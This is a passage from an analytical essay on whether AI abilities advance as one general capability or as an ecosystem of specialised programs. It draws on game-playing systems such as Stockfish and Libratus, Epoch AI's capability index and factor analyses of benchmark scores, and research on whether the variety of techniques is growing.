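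But computing power did not determine the pace of progress. Pluribus used a fiftieth as many processors during play as Libratus had two years earlier, and hardware that doubled in speed every two years would explain only a twofold reduction. Ataraxos cost far less to train than DeepNash even at 2025 prices for both, so cheaper chips explain none of the saving. More computation also doesn't help a method that keeps cycling through the same strategies, as plain self-play does in rock-paper-scissors.

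It is reasonable to call regret minimisation a form of learning, since the program improves by playing against itself, and so to put poker on Sutton's list. General mathematics beat poker knowledge, but people had to discover that mathematics, and it sometimes reduced the computation needed by a factor of hundreds. The poker record therefore supports the claim that general methods beat special knowledge, but not the claim that computation is the only thing that matters in the long run.

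Sutton's second premise also needs a condition. Search and learning turned computation into strength in games because a program can try a move, see who wins, and repeat this millions of times. In Quanta Magazine's 2018 article, the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn noted that all these results came from worlds that a computer can simulate perfectly, whereas it cannot do this for a robot's hand screwing on a bottle cap. In the same article, Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington said he was "not sure the ideas in AlphaZero generalize readily". DeepMind hoped at the time that these ideas would help with protein folding. AlphaFold solved much of that problem, but it learned mainly from known protein structures, not by playing against itself.

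The method carried over much better to mathematics. Gaël Varoquaux, a French machine learning researcher, explains that this is because a proof checker can immediately determine whether a proof is valid, just as the rules of Go determine who has won. AlphaProof used this kind of reinforcement learning to reach silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and by late 2026 AI systems were settling research problems that had been open for decades. Varoquaux's condition, fast trials with reliably checked results, predicts this spread better than either slogan, and it doesn't depend on whether a problem looks like a game.

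### A general model that calls a chess engine

If somebody asks a language model for the best chess move, the model could run Stockfish and report the answer. Kelly could say that the chess came from the specialist program, while Hassabis could say that the model understood the request, knew which tool to use and would do the same for a tax question. Drexler predicted this arrangement in 2019, when he wrote that high-level services would delegate tasks to narrower ones. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend it, as long as engineers design the coordination instead of assuming it will work.

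Both sides expect this, so the example can't decide between them. It is more informative to look at how well the model plays without the engine. If general models caught up with Stockfish unaided, Kelly's premise that a general unit can't beat a specialised one would be false for chess. So far they are much weaker than Stockfish.

The other question is whether the model can build a tool that does not exist yet. Chollet argued that when an engineer writes a program to solve a puzzle, the intelligence belongs to the engineer, because only the engineer could have solved a different puzzle instead. By his standard, a model shows very little intelligence when it calls Stockfish and much more when it writes a new StarCraft bot in an hour. The bots in *StarSkirmish Bench* were specialised and mediocre, but general systems wrote them. If such models improve, the ecosystem of specialised programs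 will keep growing, as Kelly would expect, but one kind of general system will be writing them, as Sutton would expect.

### What the programs passed on

Individual techniques have spread between the games more freely than whole programs have. Learned evaluation went from backgammon to Go, and from there to chess and poker. ReBeL reuses AlphaGo Zero's idea of training neural networks on the results of search. Search methods have spread much less, and in 2026 the best programs still look ahead in quite different ways, though almost all of them now evaluate with trained neural networks. In the table, a dash in the last column means that no later program discussed here clearly borrowed anything from that entry.

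| Program | Search | Source of evaluation | Learning | Equilibrium method | Passed on to later programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (1990s) | one or two plies | neural network | self-play | none | self-taught evaluation, to Go programs; tuning technology, to Deep Blue |
| Deep Blue (1997) | alpha-beta with extensions | hand-written formula | some tuning of weights | none | – (Stockfish shares its older alpha-beta search) |
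| Crazy Stone (2006) | MCTS | random playouts | none at first | none | MCTS, to AlphaGo |
| AlphaGo (2016) | MCTS | value network and playouts | human games, then self-play | none | policy and value networks, to AlphaZero |
| AlphaZero (2017) | MCTS | one network | self-play, with search as teacher | none | whole method, to Leela, KataGo and MuZero |
| MuZero (2019) | MCTS inside a learned model | one network | own games, with search as teacher | none | method, to video compression |
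| Stockfish (2026) | alpha-beta | small network | positions that Leela scored | none | move scores, to DeepMind's 2024 chess network and Queen |
| Cepheus (2015) | none during play | none needed | regret totals, no network | CFR+ | CFR+, to DeepStack |
| Libratus (2017) | solves the rest of the hand | results at the end of the hand | regret totals, no network | CFR with sampling | blueprint and search during play, to Pluribus |
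| DeepStack (2017) | to the end of a betting round | network that values every possible hand | random situations, solved in advance | CFR | values for belief states, to ReBeL and Student of Games |
| ReBeL (2020) | a few actions ahead | network that values every possible hand | self-play, with search as teacher | CFR | – |
| Student of Games (2021) | growing tree, partly with AlphaGo's selection rule | network | self-play and saved positions | CFR | – |
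| Ataraxos (2025) | sampled playouts of 40 plies | network | self-play | penalties that stop circling | – |
| General language models (2026) | written reasoning | network trained on text | text, then reinforcement learning | none | explanations, to Queen; code, to StarCraft bots |

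## Measurements: do AI abilities rise together, and is research becoming more or less varied?

The two views lead to different predictions, which could be tested with measurements. On the single-line view, a model that beats its rivals at mathematics should usually beat them at programming and law too, and researchers should settle on a few general methods. On the ecosystem view, a lead in one field should often not carry over to others, and the number of methods in use should grow. Researchers have often measured whether language models' abilities rise together, but they have measured the variety of techniques much less.

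### One number from many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as Epoch AI's 100 chess puzzles. Each benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty, and no model has taken them all. Epoch AI combines dozens of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using item response theory, a method from school testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

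1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. This is essentially the Elo formula with the benchmark in the opponent's place. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles that grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper on measuring intelligence.

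| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Estimating a model's capability reverses this calculation, working from scores back to capability. Suppose a model scores 59% on WeirdML, which corresponds to a capability of 150, and 48% on ARC-AGI, which corresponds to 145. If both tests are equally noisy, the best combined estimate is about 145.6. This is much closer to the ARC-AGI figure because ARC-AGI has the steeper curve, so its score determines capability more precisely.

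Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, estimating the difficulties and slopes from the scores instead of setting them by hand. It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a value. The formula determines the spacing of the points, so a rise from 150 to 160 represents the same improvement as one from 140 to 150 only if the formula is right. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes that describing a model with a single number is "over-simplified".

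Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch AI's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, and lists GPT-6 Astra at 169. Astra's score presumably changed because Epoch AI recalculates the index as results come in and had just changed its statistical method. The new method gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

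Epoch AI calculates separate scores from mathematics and software benchmarks. In Lee's figures, Astra scored 170 for mathematics, which is the performance expected of a model with an overall score of 170, and 164 for software. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra for software, at 167, but lower overall. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so Astra's six-point gap equals about five months of progress. The gap is small compared with the rise from 143 for o1 in December 2024 to 174 for Fable 5.2.

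The index compares models with each other, and a record score doesn't mean a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### How much one factor explains

A single index makes sense only if models rank in a similar order on most of the benchmarks. Epoch AI compared about 15 benchmarks that had enough models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank in a different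 category nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another benchmark in the same category.

Statisticians describe the same pattern by asking how much of the variation between models one factor explains, meaning one weighted combination of all the scores. If every pair among *k* benchmarks has a correlation of *r*, the share is

(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

With 15 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, that is about 75%. With no correlation it would be 7%.

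Recent studies with other benchmarks found similar shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the share is almost 70%, though two smaller factors were also larger than random data would produce. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a share of 79.4% in a snapshot of leading models. That factor carries as much information as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks, compared with at most about 1.8 in random data.

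Older analyses gave more varied results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews one that found three related abilities (language modelling, comprehension and reasoning), with comprehension explaining the most variation in scores, at 33%. Another found a general factor that explained 65.6%, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because each study used its own tests and models.

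The lowest recent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written soon after the release of Gemini 3 in November 2025. One factor explained about half the variation in scores, after the author had filled in missing scores with estimates from similar data. Models with more of the second factor were relatively strong at long tasks that involve using software, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The author struggled to interpret this factor until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the most of it were all Anthropic's, and the five with the least were all OpenAI's.

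The second factor was only borderline significant and might have been noise, but the same split appeared again a year later, when Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but rates it bad at software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first overall, with GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on building 3D experiences and on a robotics test. These gaps are modest but have lasted through several generations of models, which suggests that the companies are choosing to train for different things.

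A single capability number works less well when people are compared with models, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, and others are the reverse. In the ECI formula, the more capable of two test-takers has the higher expected score on every benchmark, so if a person beats a model on visual puzzles and the model beats the person on physics, no pair of capability numbers can fit both results. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore gives each test-taker four skills instead of one, and each benchmark its own weight for each skill. This is close to Kelly's comparison of people with squirrels. The one-factor results come from comparing language models with each other, so they can't show that one factor would also fit people.

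### Why the scores rise together

A strong general factor does not prove that there is one underlying ability. Suppose a company has two separate teams, one training its models on mathematics and the other training the same models on legal documents. If both teams make progress every year, each new model will be better than the last at both subjects, and the two scores will correlate almost perfectly even though neither kind of training helps with the other subject.

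This affects the real data too. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. One test in its comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would rank those two in the same order. The 79.4% from a snapshot of leading models is better evidence, because time probably explains less of the difference between them. But those models still differ in size and in how much their developers spent.

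The post on Claudiness contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, models have a single ability that developers can only raise or lower. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look about the same in both. The deep world resembles the single-line view. The contingent world has the variety that the ecosystem view describes, but inside one system.

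There is some evidence for each. Early language models, trained only to predict text, overtook many programs that specialists had built for particular language tasks. The whole index also rose faster with reasoning models. The top score among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year, less than half the rate for reasoning models. On the other hand, Anthropic concentrated on programming, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if all skills improved together. The author leans slightly towards the contingent world but calls the evidence weak.

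One way to find out would be to test models on an unusual task that nobody had trained them for and see whether the results followed the general factor. Chess is an imperfect candidate. Eight models have both an index value and one of the Lichess-based ratings from the section on language models: Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.3 for all eight models and about 0.7 without the two Gemini models.

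Chess skill roughly follows general capability among OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while the two Gemini models play far better than expected from their index values. Google may have trained them on more chess, or something else in their training may have helped. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, and their narrow range of index values weakens any correlation. Still, chess skill seems to vary with the developer as well as with general capability. Similarly, the StarCraft bots' scores followed general capability only weakly.

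### The programs that no index includes

Epoch AI describes the index as a measure of language model capability. Stockfish, KataGo, Libratus and Ataraxos have no index value because they can't take any of the tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its own field. The index leaves out benchmarks that use Elo-style ratings, because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Outside games, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician of May 2026 is also listed in Epoch AI's data without a value.

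An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that three language models and three specialised programs all try three games.

| System | Chess | Go | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Language model B | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Language model C | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Chess program | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Go program | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Poker program | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Among the language models, the correlation between chess and Go is exactly 1, and one factor explains all the variation in their scores. Among all six systems, the correlation is about −0.4, because a system that is excellent at one game is usually very poor at the others. Real scores would be messier, but the specialists would still lower the correlation.

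Including the specialists doesn't settle the matter either, because there is no obvious rule for how many to include. Adding all of the world's hundreds of chess engines would lower the correlation further without revealing anything new about AI. A defender of the single-line view can reasonably say that general models are the right systems to measure because most of the money and effort now goes into them. But a strong general factor among those models is no evidence against the ecosystem view, because the sample leaves out the systems that view is about.

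The result also depends on whether one compares systems or years. If the table had a row for each year from 1997 to 2026, showing the strength of the best program at each game, scores in chess, Go and poker would all rise together, although quite different programs produced the gains. AI abilities therefore rise together for the field over time and for language models, but not in a sample with a large share of specialised programs.

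### Is the variety of techniques growing?

To measure variety, researchers have to sort techniques into kinds and count them in a way that gives little weight to rare ones. A common measure is the effective number of kinds, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If three methods each account for a third of the papers in a field, the effective number is 3. If one accounts for 80% and the others for 10% each, it is 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5, although all three methods are still in use.

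The studies that come closest to showing whether AI research is becoming more or less varied predate ChatGPT. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, found that the diversity of topics in AI preprints had stagnated in the preceding years. Research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research, and company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Bernard Koch and colleagues, found that between 2015 and 2020 researchers working on a given task increasingly concentrated on the same few datasets.

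Both results are evidence against the ecosystem view's claim that research is branching out in all directions. However, they cover the years before general language models took over much of the field. They also measure what researchers write about, while the ecosystem view is mainly about which techniques work best. A field could publish thousands of papers on one method while older methods remained the best for their tasks.

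For the games, a count of the techniques in the leading programs is possible.

| Game | Early 2017 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | hand-written formula, alpha-beta search | small neural network, alpha-beta search |
| Go | neural networks and playouts, MCTS | neural network, MCTS |
| Two-player no-limit poker | regret totals without a network, CFR on the rest of the hand | neural networks, CFR on part of the hand |

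The poker entry for 2026 is Supremus, which has the best published result against Slumbot. Since 2017, the leading programs in the three games have gone from three ways of judging a situation to one, but the number of ways they look ahead is still three. Three games are a tiny sample, and whether they show research becoming less varied depends on which part of the program one counts.

The same thing happens inside the networks. The transformer has spread from language to Leela Chess Zero, KataGo and DeepMind's 2024 chess network, so the networks used at the top of these games have become more alike. Stockfish, with its small, fast network, is the exception. Researchers now reuse one design in many specialised systems, and in this sense general components and specialised programs have spread together.

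Outside games, the post on Claudiness describes the current field as dominated by models that at least try to do everything, with a few prominent exceptions for programming. In biology, Bogaart and colleagues report that researchers now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools like AlphaFold. But their uses for language models include literature reviews, writing and coding, which AlphaFold doesn't do. The count therefore shows that general models are spreading quickly in a field where specialised tools were already strong, but not that they are replacing those tools.

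### Measurements that would separate the views

An experiment on transfer would directly test the deep world against the contingent one. A developer could take one finished model, train one copy further on mathematics, another on law and another on chess, and give every copy all the tests. If chess training raised the law score, the two skills would share something. If each copy improved only at its own subject, the general factor would mostly reflect developers investing in every subject at once. Comparing Claude with OpenAI's models is only a rough version of this experiment, because those models also differ in many other ways. None of the benchmark studies above ran the full experiment, and the companies with the largest models are in the best position to do it properly.

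To test the claim that specialists will stay ahead, researchers could fix a list of tasks and record each year whether the best system for each one is a specialist or a general model, and how large the gap is between the two. If the ecosystem view is right, specialists will keep their lead on most tasks, or lose it on old ones while gaining it on new ones. If the single-line view is right, the share of tasks they lead will shrink towards zero.

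Parts of this record exist. General models have overtaken specialised programs on many language tasks, but specialised programs are still far ahead in chess and StarCraft. The ECI can't fill the gaps because it scores only general models. A complete record would also have to include tasks that nobody has yet built a specialised program for, because a list of only famous games would favour the specialists.
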